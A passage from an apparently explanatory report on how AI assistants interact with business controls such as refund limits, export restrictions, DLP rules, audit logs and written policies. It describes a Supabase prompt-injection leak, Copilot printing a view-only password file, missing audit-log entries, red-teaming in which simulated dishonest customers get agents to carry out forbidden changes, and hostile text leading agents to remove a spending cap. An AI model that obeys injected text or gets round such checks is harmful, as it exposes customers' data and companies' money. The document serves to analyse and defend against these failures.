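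The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News called, so no court had to decide. Contrary to Edelstein's headline, nobody forced it to pay, though embarrassment may have played a part. Giacomelli would have had a much stronger apparent authority argument than the Tahoe customer, because he thought he was texting with an employee and the price was believable.

### Who paid the money

Air Canada lost C$812.02 and the Toronto dealership lost about C$7,000 because of promises their chatbots made. Neither chatbot issued the money itself, as a tribunal ordered the first payment and a manager agreed to the second. These cases confirm that a chatbot's promises can be expensive, but they are not evidence about tools that let a chatbot issue refunds.

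A refund tool that pays too much would be harder to notice than a broken promise. Customers who don't get a promised discount complain, and may call a reporter or go to court, but a customer who receives $570 without a supervisor's approval has no reason to. The shop's records show three ordinary refunds, each under the limit. Even a company that discovers the error has little reason to announce it. Published cases will therefore tend to overrepresent broken promises, and they can't show how often assistants overpay.

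The lamp shop can check its records by adding up the refunds on each order and listing every order where the total exceeded the price, or exceeded $200 without a supervisor's approval.

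## Limits on reading: data export and confidential files

A company may never notice that its assistant has revealed too much information, because no balance changes, whereas it can at least find excessive payments in its records.

Access rights determine which records a person may open. Most older systems also limit how many records she can view in practice and what she can do with them. Suppose an employee at a lamp shop can look up any of its 10,000 customers, because any of them might phone. Her screen shows one customer at a time, only a manager can export the whole list, and the software logs every page she opens. The shop allows her to read any record but never intended her to take a copy of them all.

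If she needs 30 seconds to open a page and copy the address, the full list takes her about 83 hours. An assistant whose lookup tool takes half a second per customer needs about 83 minutes, or less if it makes several calls at once. The export rule doesn't stop the assistant because it is checked only when someone presses the export button, which the assistant doesn't use.

### Many records in one answer

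Tenable tried to limit its test travel agent, the one that gave away a free trip, to one reservation at a time. The researchers gave it SharePoint's "get item" action, which fetches a single record by its number, instead of "get items", which fetches many. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the action once for each number and returned all three in one message, including the made-up credit card details.

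Tenable limited the action to one record per call but set no limit for the whole conversation, much as the lamp shop capped each refund but not the total. More importantly, the agent needed a server-side check that the reservation belonged to the user. The researchers got other people's card details just by trying reservation numbers, so even a limit of one record per conversation would have shown a stranger's card to anyone who asked.

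An ownership check does not restrict the lamp shop's employee, who may open any record. The server could instead count how many different customers' records she receives each day, across all her conversations, and require a manager's approval after 50. This works only if the server can identify her. If the assistant uses a service account, the server attributes all the staff's requests to that one account, and a limit high enough for the whole staff is far too high to stop one employee from stealing records.

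Counting records doesn't stop summaries from revealing confidential data. Suppose a payroll assistant won't tell a team leader what anyone earns but will give her averages. Her five employees earn $60,000 on average. A sixth joins, and the average rises to $62,000. The new employee therefore earns 6 × $62,000 − 5 × $60,000 = $72,000. A reporting screen can refuse to show averages for small groups, but an assistant that does its own arithmetic has no such rule unless someone adds one. Similarly, a one-sentence summary of a forty-page takeover plan can include the price, and software that watches for large files leaving the company won't flag it.

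A summary can also reach people who couldn't open the original. Channel Agent answers questions in Microsoft Teams group channels. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it might summarize a file for colleagues who aren't allowed to read it. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. The warning helps, but it leaves the decision to an employee who probably doesn't know what each colleague may read.

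### Row-level security and service accounts

Some companies put the ownership check inside the database. With **row-level security**, the database returns only the rows that the current user may see, whichever program sends the request. This comes close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, but it depends on the database identifying the user correctly.

In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated the weakness with Supabase, a company that provides databases to app developers. In the demonstration, a developer had connected an AI coding tool to an app's database through MCP, and an outsider had left instructions in one of the app's text fields. When the tool read the field, it followed the instructions, fetched private data and wrote it back where the outsider could see it. Row-level security would have blocked the outsider's own account from reading that data.

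In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, maintaining that the rules "remain fully enforced", but adds that the connection may run at a higher privilege and did so in this case. Both statements can be true, though the concession makes the denial much less reassuring. The database applied its rules to the account that made the request, and the rules let that account read other people's rows. This is a case of borrowed authority triggered by prompt injection.

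Supabase reported no leak at any customer. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands inside them, and had tested these on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It acknowledged that the warnings reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have kept the data from getting out in this case because it left through a write. But an assistant that can also send email could still leak data that way.

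Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. That is sound for a developer building an app, but useless to a company whose support assistant exists to look up those records. Such a company would get more from a connector that uses the database's existing permissions and row-level rules, which is one of the improvements on Supabase's list.

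### Files that people may view but not copy

*Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes a case from Pen Test Partners, a firm that companies hire to attack their own systems. On a client's SharePoint site, the testers found a file with a name like "Passwords.txt" beside an encrypted spreadsheet. Their account had only "Restricted View", a permission that lets people read a file in the browser but not download it, and SharePoint blocked them from even viewing this file. The testers then asked the site's built-in Copilot agent for the file, and it printed the contents, including the passwords that opened the spreadsheet.

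The agent bypassed the old interface's view-only display by reading the file as text. Barradell-Johns does not report a response from Microsoft.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) objects that the attacker must already control an employee's account, that Copilot can read only what that account can read, and that the client could have hidden the whole site from Copilot with tools it already had. These objections are fair when the threat is an intruder. But companies also use view-only access for people they have let in on purpose, such as a contractor who already has an account and may consult a price list but shouldn't keep a copy.

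The critique also guesses that the client had switched on a different setting, the block download policy, which covers a whole site. An earlier test makes that unlikely. Tony Redmond, lead author of *Office 365 for IT Pros*, found that Copilot could locate files on such a site but couldn't use their contents, as he reports in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*. The policy apparently removes the user's right to extract text, and that restriction applies to Copilot too.

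When a company encrypts a file with Microsoft's software, it can grant separate **usage rights** for viewing, printing, forwarding and copying. The right to copy text, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT, is much older than Copilot. If an employee may view an encrypted file but lacks EXTRACT, Copilot normally gives her a link to the file but doesn't summarize it. The developers treated a summary as a kind of copy, which seems correct, so the old control still applies in Copilot.

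Google made a similar choice for Drive. Its *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files* explains that Drive checks these restrictions when either the user or Gemini, Google's assistant, tries to open a file. As a result, someone who is allowed to read a long restricted report can't ask Gemini to shorten it.

To an employee, all of these restrictions look like a missing download or copy button, but they affect an assistant very differently.

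| Restriction | What it stops a person doing | What the assistant can do with the file | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint's Restricted View | Downloading, copying, printing | Print its text in the chat | Barradell-Johns |
| SharePoint's block download policy | Downloading, printing | Find it, but not use its contents | Practical 365 |
| No-copying setting on a SharePoint library | Copying text from a downloaded file | Summarize it while it stays in SharePoint | Microsoft |
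| Encryption without EXTRACT | Copying text | Link to it, but usually not summarize it | Microsoft |
| Google Drive's ban on downloading, copying and printing | All three | Nothing | Google |

The no-copying setting on a SharePoint library fails with Copilot because SharePoint applies the restriction when somebody downloads a file, and Copilot reads the file without downloading it.

*Bypass SharePoint Restricted View to exfiltrate data using Copilot AI and more* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) lists several ways around Restricted View that need no assistant, starting with pen and paper. So for most files, Copilot saves time for someone determined to copy them. The password file was a more serious failure because the testers had found no other way to open it.

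### The Copilot confidentiality fault

Microsoft's customers can put a **sensitivity label** such as "Confidential" on an email or document. They can also write a **data loss prevention** (DLP) rule that restricts what people or programs may do with items with that label. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches employees' files and mail, did not follow one kind of DLP rule.

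Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory on the fault, CW1226324, dated February 3. The affected companies had a rule forbidding Copilot to process anything with the Confidential label. Because of what Microsoft called a "code issue", Copilot still picked up emails with that label from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault does not seem to have affected other folders.

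Customers had reported the problem by January 21, 13 days before the advisory. It is unclear whether that date marks the first complaint or the software update that caused the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, so the fault may have started earlier. Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but on February 19 the fix still had not reached some customers.

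Few people noticed the advisory until BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later, perhaps because Microsoft had described the fault as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which could just mean that the summaries were bad.

Microsoft says the fault did not give "anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the emails herself, and Copilot returned them only to her. This is a good answer to the fear that colleagues could read each other's confidential mail. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. The policies were still switched on, but Copilot did not apply them in two folders, and a customer would reasonably call that a failure of the policies.

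The answer also covers only who could read the emails. If a company had promised a client that no AI system would process certain messages, Copilot would have broken that promise by processing them, regardless of who saw the result. An employee might also ask Copilot for a project update, receive a paragraph based on a confidential email she has forgotten, and forward that paragraph to a supplier. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organizations.

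### A legacy control or a restated one?

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, describes the fault as established controls that stopped working as intended once AI processing arrived. Sensitivity labels and DLP rules predate Copilot, so at first sight the fault looks like a new assistant bypassing an old control. A company that had labelled its mail for years would expect those labels to keep working.

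But the rule that failed was a new one that Microsoft had created for Copilot. DLP rules had usually stopped information from leaving a company, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) called blocking the use of information inside the company a new step. According to Microsoft's documentation, applying a DLP policy to Copilot disables every other location for that policy, so the same policy can't also cover Outlook. The old interface had also never stopped an employee from searching her own sent mail and quoting it.

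The older EXTRACT right would not have helped either. Whoever encrypts an item always keeps every right to it, so Copilot may return a user's own encrypted mail to her. Sent Items and Drafts, the two folders where the Copilot rule failed, consist mostly of the user's own mail, so that rule was probably the only control on them.

The restated control that failed was really a new rule that used an old label. Customers lost a protection they had deliberately set up, even though the fault did not violate control parity as defined, because Copilot was still no more permissive than Outlook had always been. Parity is therefore too low a standard for a company that wants an AI system to see less than its employees do.

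A rule written separately for an assistant also works only in the places where developers have connected it. According to Microsoft's documentation, this one covers only emails sent since January 1, 2025, and does not cover calendar invitations or the contents of files that a user uploads into the chat. It originally covered stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that it would extend to Office files in all locations, including an employee's own computer, from mid-April. Each of these boundaries needs its own test. Office 365 for IT Pros remarks that Sent Items would have been an easy folder to check, since confidential messages end up there.

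The rule doesn't cover other companies' assistants. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, connected to SharePoint, all read a labelled file that a DLP policy blocked for Copilot. This is unsurprising because the policy was for Copilot, though Microsoft presents it as a security gap in its rivals' products. A more serious finding is that the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel bypassed an old control: they summarized an encrypted file that the user had opened without the right to extract text, while Copilot refused. Microsoft sells the product that did best in the comparison and seems to have tried only one request per condition, so other testers should repeat the work before anyone relies on the details.

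### Reads missing from the audit log

If a company can't prevent an employee from reading too much, it can at least record what she read. Microsoft's audit log records each time someone opens a SharePoint file. If Copilot reads the file for her, the log should contain a different kind of entry that names the file.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries left out the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this happened when Copilot summarized a file without linking to it. Copilot's software may have compiled the entry from the links in its reply rather than the files it had read, though Microsoft did not confirm this. An employee could cause the omission on purpose by asking Copilot not to link to the file. It could also happen by accident, as it did when Korman was testing a product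 that relied on the log.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for August 17. It declined to issue a public vulnerability number because customers did not have to install anything, and it told Korman that it had no plans to inform them. Customers did not need notice to get the fix, but a hospital that must account for every access to patient files needs to know that some entries may be missing from its old logs. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem to Microsoft about a year before.

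The known log entries were incomplete, but nobody has shown that they contained false information, so the headline of heise online's *AI assistant*, which says Copilot "falsified" the logs, is too strong. The fix seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that when Copilot was asked to summarize a document without linking to it, the new entry named the files it had consulted.

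Some gaps remain by design. Microsoft's documentation states that the log does not record when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript. SharePoint shows users a simpler list of who has viewed a file. Barradell-Johns found that reading a file through an agent did not appear on this list, although a separate tool for administrators records it. A file's owner who checks the list for unfamiliar names would therefore miss a colleague who used the agent. A company's own alerts may also miss this access if they are triggered only by the older kind of log entry.

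More complete logs also carry a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a court opponent could demand every file that Copilot consulted, even briefly, while answering a question. Copilot may look through many files that the employee never sees. But the saved conversations that worry Redgrave might also help a company identify some of the file reads that its audit log missed before August 2025, because a summary can reveal which file it came from.

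## How reliably models keep rules that are only written down

If the lamp shop connects its refund tool directly to the payment function, the 30-day limit exists on the chat path only as a sentence in the system prompt. The shop then relies on the model to follow that sentence in every conversation, even when a customer wants a refund after the limit. Researchers have measured how often models follow such rules, mostly by having other models play the customers.

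### τ²-bench

Much of this work uses a test that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe in *τ²-Bench*. It covers an invented airline, shop and phone company. Each has a written policy, a database of fictional customers, and tools for reading and changing the records. The airline has 2,000 reservations, and its agent has six tools for reading records and six for changing them.

Some rules exist only in the policy. For example, the phone company's agent must confirm that a bill is overdue before asking for payment, because the software behind the tool doesn't check.

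A language model plays the customer, following a script that describes what she wants and knows. In the phone company scenario, she also has a simulated phone. If her mobile data isn't working, the agent can't fix it directly and has to talk her through steps such as turning off airplane mode.

When the conversation ends, software typically compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent that refuses to change a booking fails if it has already made the change. Some tasks also test what the agent told the customer, and the phone company's tasks test whether the customer's phone now works.

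The simulated customers also make mistakes, which account for part of any agent's failure rate. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the shop's conversations and 16% of the phone company's, though they considered the errors critical in only 12% and 6% of conversations.

An average score doesn't reveal whether an agent fails on the same requests every time or on different ones at random. Researchers therefore repeat each task and report **Pass^k**, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If it succeeds in c runs out of n, its score for that task is

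**Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant correctly refuses a late refund in three runs out of four. Its Pass^1 is 3/4. There are six ways to choose two of the four runs, and three of them contain only successes, so its Pass^2 is 3/6. Its Pass^4 is zero because it did not succeed every time. The researchers then average over all the tasks. When they run each task four times, Pass^4 is simply the share of tasks that the agent always got right.

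This standard is harsh for a conversation but reasonable for a rule, because the shop wouldn't keep a server check that enforced the 30-day limit only three times out of four.

### Too lenient and too strict

Kang, Yu and Hwang (*POLICYGUIDE*, 2026) used τ²-bench to compare several ways of making an agent follow its policy. Their main agent ran on GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They split the benchmark's 50 airline tasks into 24 where the agent must prevent a forbidden change and 26 where it must make a permitted one, and ran each task four times.

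With only the written policy, the agent handled forbidden requests correctly in 83 of 96 runs (86.5%), but it got only 45 of 104 permitted changes right. The airline would have lost some money on changes it should have refused, but the agent would more often have failed customers with valid requests.

The researchers then added three kinds of safeguard. **ToolGuard** turns the policy into ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs. In **PolicyGuard**, their earlier system, a second language model reads the whole conversation and either allows the call or blocks it and explains what is missing. **PolicyGuide**, their new system, follows the conversation from the start.

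| Airline tasks, GPT 5.4 | Forbidden requests, Pass^1 | Permitted changes, Pass^1 | All tasks, Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| ToolGuard | 0.969 | 0.212 | 0.520 |
| PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.979 | 0.587 | 0.620 |

ToolGuard's code cut failures on forbidden requests from 13 runs to 3, but it also cut successful permitted changes from 45 runs to 22, probably because most of the airline's rules are hard to check with code. Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline's policy, of which software can verify only 14 from the contents of the tool call. The rest depend on what the customer said or what an earlier lookup returned. If the code misjudges one of those, it can block a customer who is entitled to her change.

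This fault is in one set of guards and doesn't show that code is generally too strict. The lamp shop's server rule reads the purchase date from the order, so applying it requires no judgment.

ToolGuard raised the airline's overall Pass^4 but halved the number of permitted changes the agent completed. Pass^4 counts only tasks that succeed in all four runs, and five of the 26 permitted tasks did so with or without ToolGuard. On the other permitted tasks, the agent had 25 successful runs without ToolGuard and only two with it. Pass^4 excludes those runs, so it reflected almost none of the loss. A company testing an assistant needs both Pass^4 and the number of successful runs. It also needs to test permitted requests as well as forbidden ones, because an assistant that never changes anything would pass every test of forbidden requests.

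### The right result with a step missing

Suppose the lamp shop's assistant refunds the $60 desk lamp without looking up when the customer bought it. She bought it twelve days ago, so the refund is correct, but the assistant would also have refunded a lamp bought 45 days ago. A test that checks only the final database counts the refund as a success, because the database is the same as it would have been after a proper check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich et al., 2026) calls this a latent policy failure, because the agent reached the right result without making the required check.

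An action guard in front of the refund tool would stop the day-45 refund if it looked up the date itself. But policies also contain steps that come long before the action or after it. The phone company's agent has to handle an overdue bill in this order:

1. Check that the bill is overdue.
2. Look up the amount.
3. Send the customer a payment request.
4. Tell her to look for it.
5. Take the payment, but only after she accepts.
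6. Confirm that the bill now shows as paid before telling her so.

A guard that runs just before the payment can't enforce the last step, because that step hasn't happened yet. In much of the company's troubleshooting, only the customer's phone changes, so the agent may give her a series of bad instructions without making a tool call that a guard would inspect.

Catching a mistake late is sometimes useless. Suppose the lamp shop's policy requires the assistant to have a customer unplug a lamp before she opens it. The assistant skips this step, she opens the lamp, and it still flickers, so the assistant offers a refund. A guard that reads the conversation might detect the missing step and block the refund, but the customer has already reached into a live lamp.

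Kang and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let **D** be the set of possible first mistakes in a procedure, and let **C** be the ones that a check runs in time to stop. Even if the check never misjudges anything, it can guarantee a correct procedure only when

**C = D**

If a mistake is not among the actions a guard checks, the agent can make it before the check runs, and no later step can restore the correct order of the procedure. A guard on tools that change the database covers only mistakes that are themselves database changes. That is enough for a rule like "no refunds after 30 days", which forbids the refund itself.

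To measure how often agents skip steps, two of the researchers wrote a checklist for the phone company's tasks and applied it to 160 runs. The checklist covers identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, getting the customer's consent, making corrections in order and confirming the result. Based on their percentages, an agent with only a written policy reached the right outcome in 79 runs but completed the checklist in 28 of them. With PolicyGuard, it reached the right outcome in 88 runs and completed the checklist in 21.

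These figures probably overstate how dangerous the agents were, because a run failed the checklist if the agent missed any step. Fixing a customer's phone just before she agrees to it, for example, is a minor fault. Still, a company that judged this agent's procedure by its results would have been wrong most of the time.

### PolicyGuide

PolicyGuide is designed to catch a missing step before the agent moves on. A language model first converts the written policy into a **workflow graph**, a map of the required steps with branches for different requests. The researchers checked each graph by hand against the policy.

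Each time the customer sends a message, a second model called the verifier runs before the agent answers. For every open request, it moves forward from the last recorded step to the first incomplete one and instructs the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position, so neither model has to keep track of it. The verifier accepts the customer's statements about her own choices, such as which flight she wants, but accepts facts about her eligibility only if a tool has confirmed them.

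PolicyGuide raised the average Pass^4 across the three businesses from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from the phone company, whose score rose from 0.193 to 0.614. The airline's score rose from 0.460 to 0.620. The shop's rose from 0.596 to 0.614, a difference that could easily be chance.

The differences between the policies help explain this. More than half of the phone company's 50 requirements have to happen in a particular order, compared with only two of the airline's 43 and one of the shop's 28. A system that tracks the customer's place in a procedure helps little when the steps can come in any order.

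In one side experiment, the researchers put the workflow graph into the agent's own instructions and removed the verifier, so the agent had a better-organized version of the policy but nothing checked its compliance. Pass^4 rose slightly at the airline and the phone company, but at the shop, on a smaller set of 40 tasks, it fell from 0.575 to 0.350. A verifier that had only the original policy text did a little better at the airline and the phone company, and made no difference at the shop. Writing the rules more clearly was therefore not enough, and most of the benefit required both the graph and a separate model to follow it.

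The choice of model mattered at least as much as the safeguard. With no safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Pass^4 of 0.720 on the airline's tasks, higher than GPT 5.4's score with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard each raised Sonnet's score only to 0.780.

The scores for GPT 5.4 on its own are also surprisingly low, especially at the phone company. Developers have reported much higher scores on those tasks under their own settings, so Kang and colleagues' numbers are more useful for comparing safeguards than for judging how good the model is.

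PolicyGuide can't guarantee that rules are enforced either. It blocks the agent's first unauthorized change after each customer message and explains what is missing. If the agent ignores the explanation and immediately tries again, the change goes through. The researchers write that nobody should use it as the only control on high-stakes actions.

It adds 34 to 56 cents to each conversation, which a shop can probably afford on a $60 lamp. The delay might bother customers more. The simulated conversations took more than five times as long, lasting three to four minutes instead of well under a minute.

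### Customers who lie

Most of τ²-bench's simulated customers are honest, or at least don't plan ahead. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) replaced them with CRAFT, a group of language models that together play a dishonest customer who has read the company's policy. This is realistic for a shop, since most publish their refund rules.

The experiment used 20 forbidden requests from an earlier version of the airline test. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 42.5% of attempts with an ordinary simulated customer. CRAFT raised this rate to 70%, and it succeeded at least once in four attempts on 85% of the requests.

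A rule with no exceptions was easier for the agent to keep. When Nakash and colleagues added a rule to the shop's policy requiring the agent to verify every customer before acting, GPT-4o broke it in only 2.5% of CRAFT's attempts. Qwen2.5, another model of the period, broke it in 31.7%.

Nakash and colleagues also tried to solve the problem with better prompts. Telling the models that the policy outranked the customer did not reliably make them follow it. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked better, but CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of the airline requests when given four attempts.

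All of those models are now old. Kang and colleagues ran CRAFT against GPT 5.4 on the airline's 20 requests, and it succeeded in 20% of attempts when the agent had only the written policy. PolicyGuard reduced this to 12.5% and PolicyGuide to 8.7%. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so the fall from 70% to 20% is only a rough measure of progress, but it is too large to dismiss.

Personal agents that work for the customer have a similar weakness. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) found that hostile text could lead agents built on seven of ten models to remove a spending cap their user had set.

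### Rules and facts that the agent doesn't have

Pai and Xian's FraudBench, from August 2026, is a harder test. The agent works for a simulated bank, with 17 tools and 698 policy documents, and in each of 107 tasks a caller tries to defraud the bank or one of its customers. Four agents handled between 49% (gpt-oss-120b) and 65% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of the tasks safely.

Some tasks depend on a single detail, such as a withdrawal limit $10 above what the rules allow. Others require the agent to remember what happened earlier. For example, a caller might give a nearly correct recovery code and then, after the agent rejects it, give the exact one. The agent should no longer trust the caller, even though the code is now correct. All four agents did worst on the nine tasks involving money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. None handled more than two of these tasks safely.

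The agents failed in a third to a half of the conversations, but an agent that failed did not necessarily give money away. A language model graded each transcript against a list of requirements, and the agent failed if it missed any of them. One typical requirement is to give the correct reason when passing a case to a human colleague. An agent could therefore refuse to transfer money, call for help, and still fail because it gave the wrong reason.

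An agent might also make a bad transfer and still pass if the judge overlooked it, because the grading did not include a check of the tool calls or the database. Pai and Xian ran each task only once, and they included no honest callers, so the scores can't show how often the agents would turn away genuine customers. None of the four models is among the strongest now available. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, a company that makes software for AI agents.

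One comparison in the study is still useful. In the main results, the agent's search tool returned the right policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among the 698 by itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The lamp shop can fit its refund policy into the system prompt, but a bank can't fit 698 documents there, and a model can hardly follow a rule in a document it never opened.

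The model may also have the rule but lack the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers actions that look normal and that the user is allowed to request, but that break company policy because of something the model can't see. For example, an employee asks an assistant to send a folder to an address. Whether this breaks policy depends on who the recipient is and where the documents came from, and neither fact is in the conversation. In the experiments, models sometimes avoided the violation, sometimes committed it, and sometimes failed on safe requests.

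Even a model that has all the rules and checks each step can violate the overall policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that violate the policy even though they pass every check and no component fails. The lamp shop's three separate $190 refunds are a simple example.

### The newest models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced most of the models in these studies. The best recent evidence comes from the reverse situation, where an agent spends its owner's money and the other side may be cheating. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks.

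The results varied far more on 26 tasks with a dishonest counterpart. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. In nine cases the agent received a second bill for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine bills, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid them all.

The lamp shop's one-request rule prevents paying twice for the same thing, and a shop that chose between the two Claude models on price could regret the choice. The evidence is indirect, because buying data is a different job from applying a company's refund policy to its customers. Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the benchmark's 141 recorded scams. The benchmark paper recommends checking receipts and listed prices before the agent pays, which ordinary code can do.

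GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks, which is impressive, but 26 tasks are too few to show that a model almost never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 11% on such tasks would still pass 26 in a row about one time in twenty. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time would need about 299 successes in a row.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose the lamp shop finds a model that refuses improper refunds 99% of the time, which is much better than GPT 5.4 did on the airline's forbidden requests. If people make 100 independent attempts, the chance that the model refuses all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

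**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

| Refusal rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The shop needs a refusal rate of about 99.99% to bring the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds down to 1%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 test attempts, all of them refused.

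How much this matters depends on what an attacker gains from a success. If the model keeps the rule 99% of the time, the shop can expect to lose one refund per 100 attempts, and it may well accept that loss. The same failure rate is more serious for an assistant that resets passwords or creates administrator accounts, because one success may be all the attacker needs.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which is often untrue of real attempts. Suppose a customer could tell 100 different stories, and the model always rejects 99 of them and always accepts the other one. Its average refusal rate is 99%. A customer who picks one story at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting the refund, but one who tries each story once is certain to get it.

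Most models will be somewhere between answering purely by chance and always giving the same answer to the same story. If a model refuses 99% of the time on average across stories, repeating one randomly chosen story 100 times has at most a 63% chance of succeeding, and trying 100 different stories once each has at least a 63% chance.

The published results show the same clustering, with some requests succeeding nearly every time and others nearly never. GPT 5.4 got 64% of the airline runs right with only a written policy. If its successes had been independent, it would have got all four runs right on about 17% of the tasks (0.64⁴), but it did so on 46%. CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of attempts. If those attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once in four attempts on 99% of the requests, but it did so on 85%.

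The clustering of failures is mildly reassuring when an honest customer asks the same question twice, but much less so when an attacker can change his story after each refusal. Once he finds a story that works, he can reuse it or share it, and the shop may get a hundred successful requests in a day after months with none.

Earlier attempts in a conversation also affect later ones. Nakash and colleagues found that a customer could often reverse an early refusal by repeating the same false claim later. But once the agent had recognized bad intent or refused firmly, the attack usually failed. Starting a new chat normally removes this protection, unless the shop's software counts each customer's refused requests and stops accepting more after the first few.

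## Comparing the two paths before launch

Even a good model sometimes breaks a written rule, so a company needs to know before launch which of its old rules would depend on the model alone. It can find out by comparing the old interface and the assistant one action at a time.

Let **L** be the set of actions that a particular person can complete on the legacy path, given the present state of the records. Let **T** be the set she could complete through the assistant's tools if the model made every call she wanted. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in one set is also in the other. Capability parity is

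**L ⊆ T**

and control parity, at least for controls that can refuse an action, is the reverse:

**T ⊆ L**

An assistant with no tools has perfect control parity, because it can't do anything the old interface would block, but it is useless. An assistant that pays any refund on any order has capability parity for refunds, but it will also refund a customer for someone else's order. When an assistant has both kinds of parity, the same actions succeed through it and through the old interface. Controls that only delay or record an action need a separate comparison, because they don't change which actions succeed.

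Developers usually reach capability parity first because people complain when it is missing. If the assistant can't change a delivery date, a demonstration goes badly and someone adds a tool. The new tool often allows more than the missing action. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, describes current agents as having all-or-nothing access. A user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read and change her other events. Adding a tool like this puts the missing action in T, along with several that were never in L.

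### The case for giving an agent everything

In *Agent-native Architectures*, a guide written with the model Claude, Shipper calls capability parity the foundational principle. The agent should be able to achieve the same outcome as any action a user can take on the screen. The guide recommends a "capability map" that lists each user action beside the tool that performs it.

There are good reasons to leave an agent's tools open. If a user asks a notes app to summarize her meeting and tag the note as urgent, an agent that can write notes but not tag them can do only the first part. Small, general tools also let an agent handle requests nobody planned for, such as finding promises in her meeting notes that are missing from her task list. Developers can learn what to build next from the requests that fail. Shipper therefore wants developers to keep the decision about whether to act in the prompt,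 where it is easy to change, and to leave tools open unless someone chooses to restrict them.

The guide's default is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, although it allows validation inside tools and makes exceptions for security and data integrity. An open default suits a notes app because the user owns everything the agent can access, so her request to delete a note is all the permission it needs. But a lamp shop's customer doesn't own the shop's money, so her request for a refund still needs the shop's approval.

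*Your App Is Your Agent*, from the software company Builder.io, gets closer to control parity by having the button and the agent call the same underlying action. A rule inside that action then applies to both, but a rule enforced only by hiding the button still doesn't apply to the agent. A capability map won't show this gap because it has no column for controls.

### Adding the controls

A company can add that column, and a few more, in seven steps.

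1. List every action that each tool permits, including every field it can write and how many records it can return.
2. Find the route by which people do the same thing today, or note that there isn't one.
3. Record every control on that route, including whatever the staff check.
4. Mark where the company enforces each control.
5. Imagine that the screens are gone, and see which controls still apply.
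6. Rank the gaps by the harm they allow and by whether the company can undo it.
7. Give each gap a remedy, or name the person who has decided to accept it.

The list in step 1 has to come from the code, because a tool's name doesn't show which fields the model fills in. Mellafe Zuvic found that the Stripe Agent Toolkit passes on the model's values for amount, currency, customer, price, quantity and redirect address. Each of those fields needs its own line in the list.

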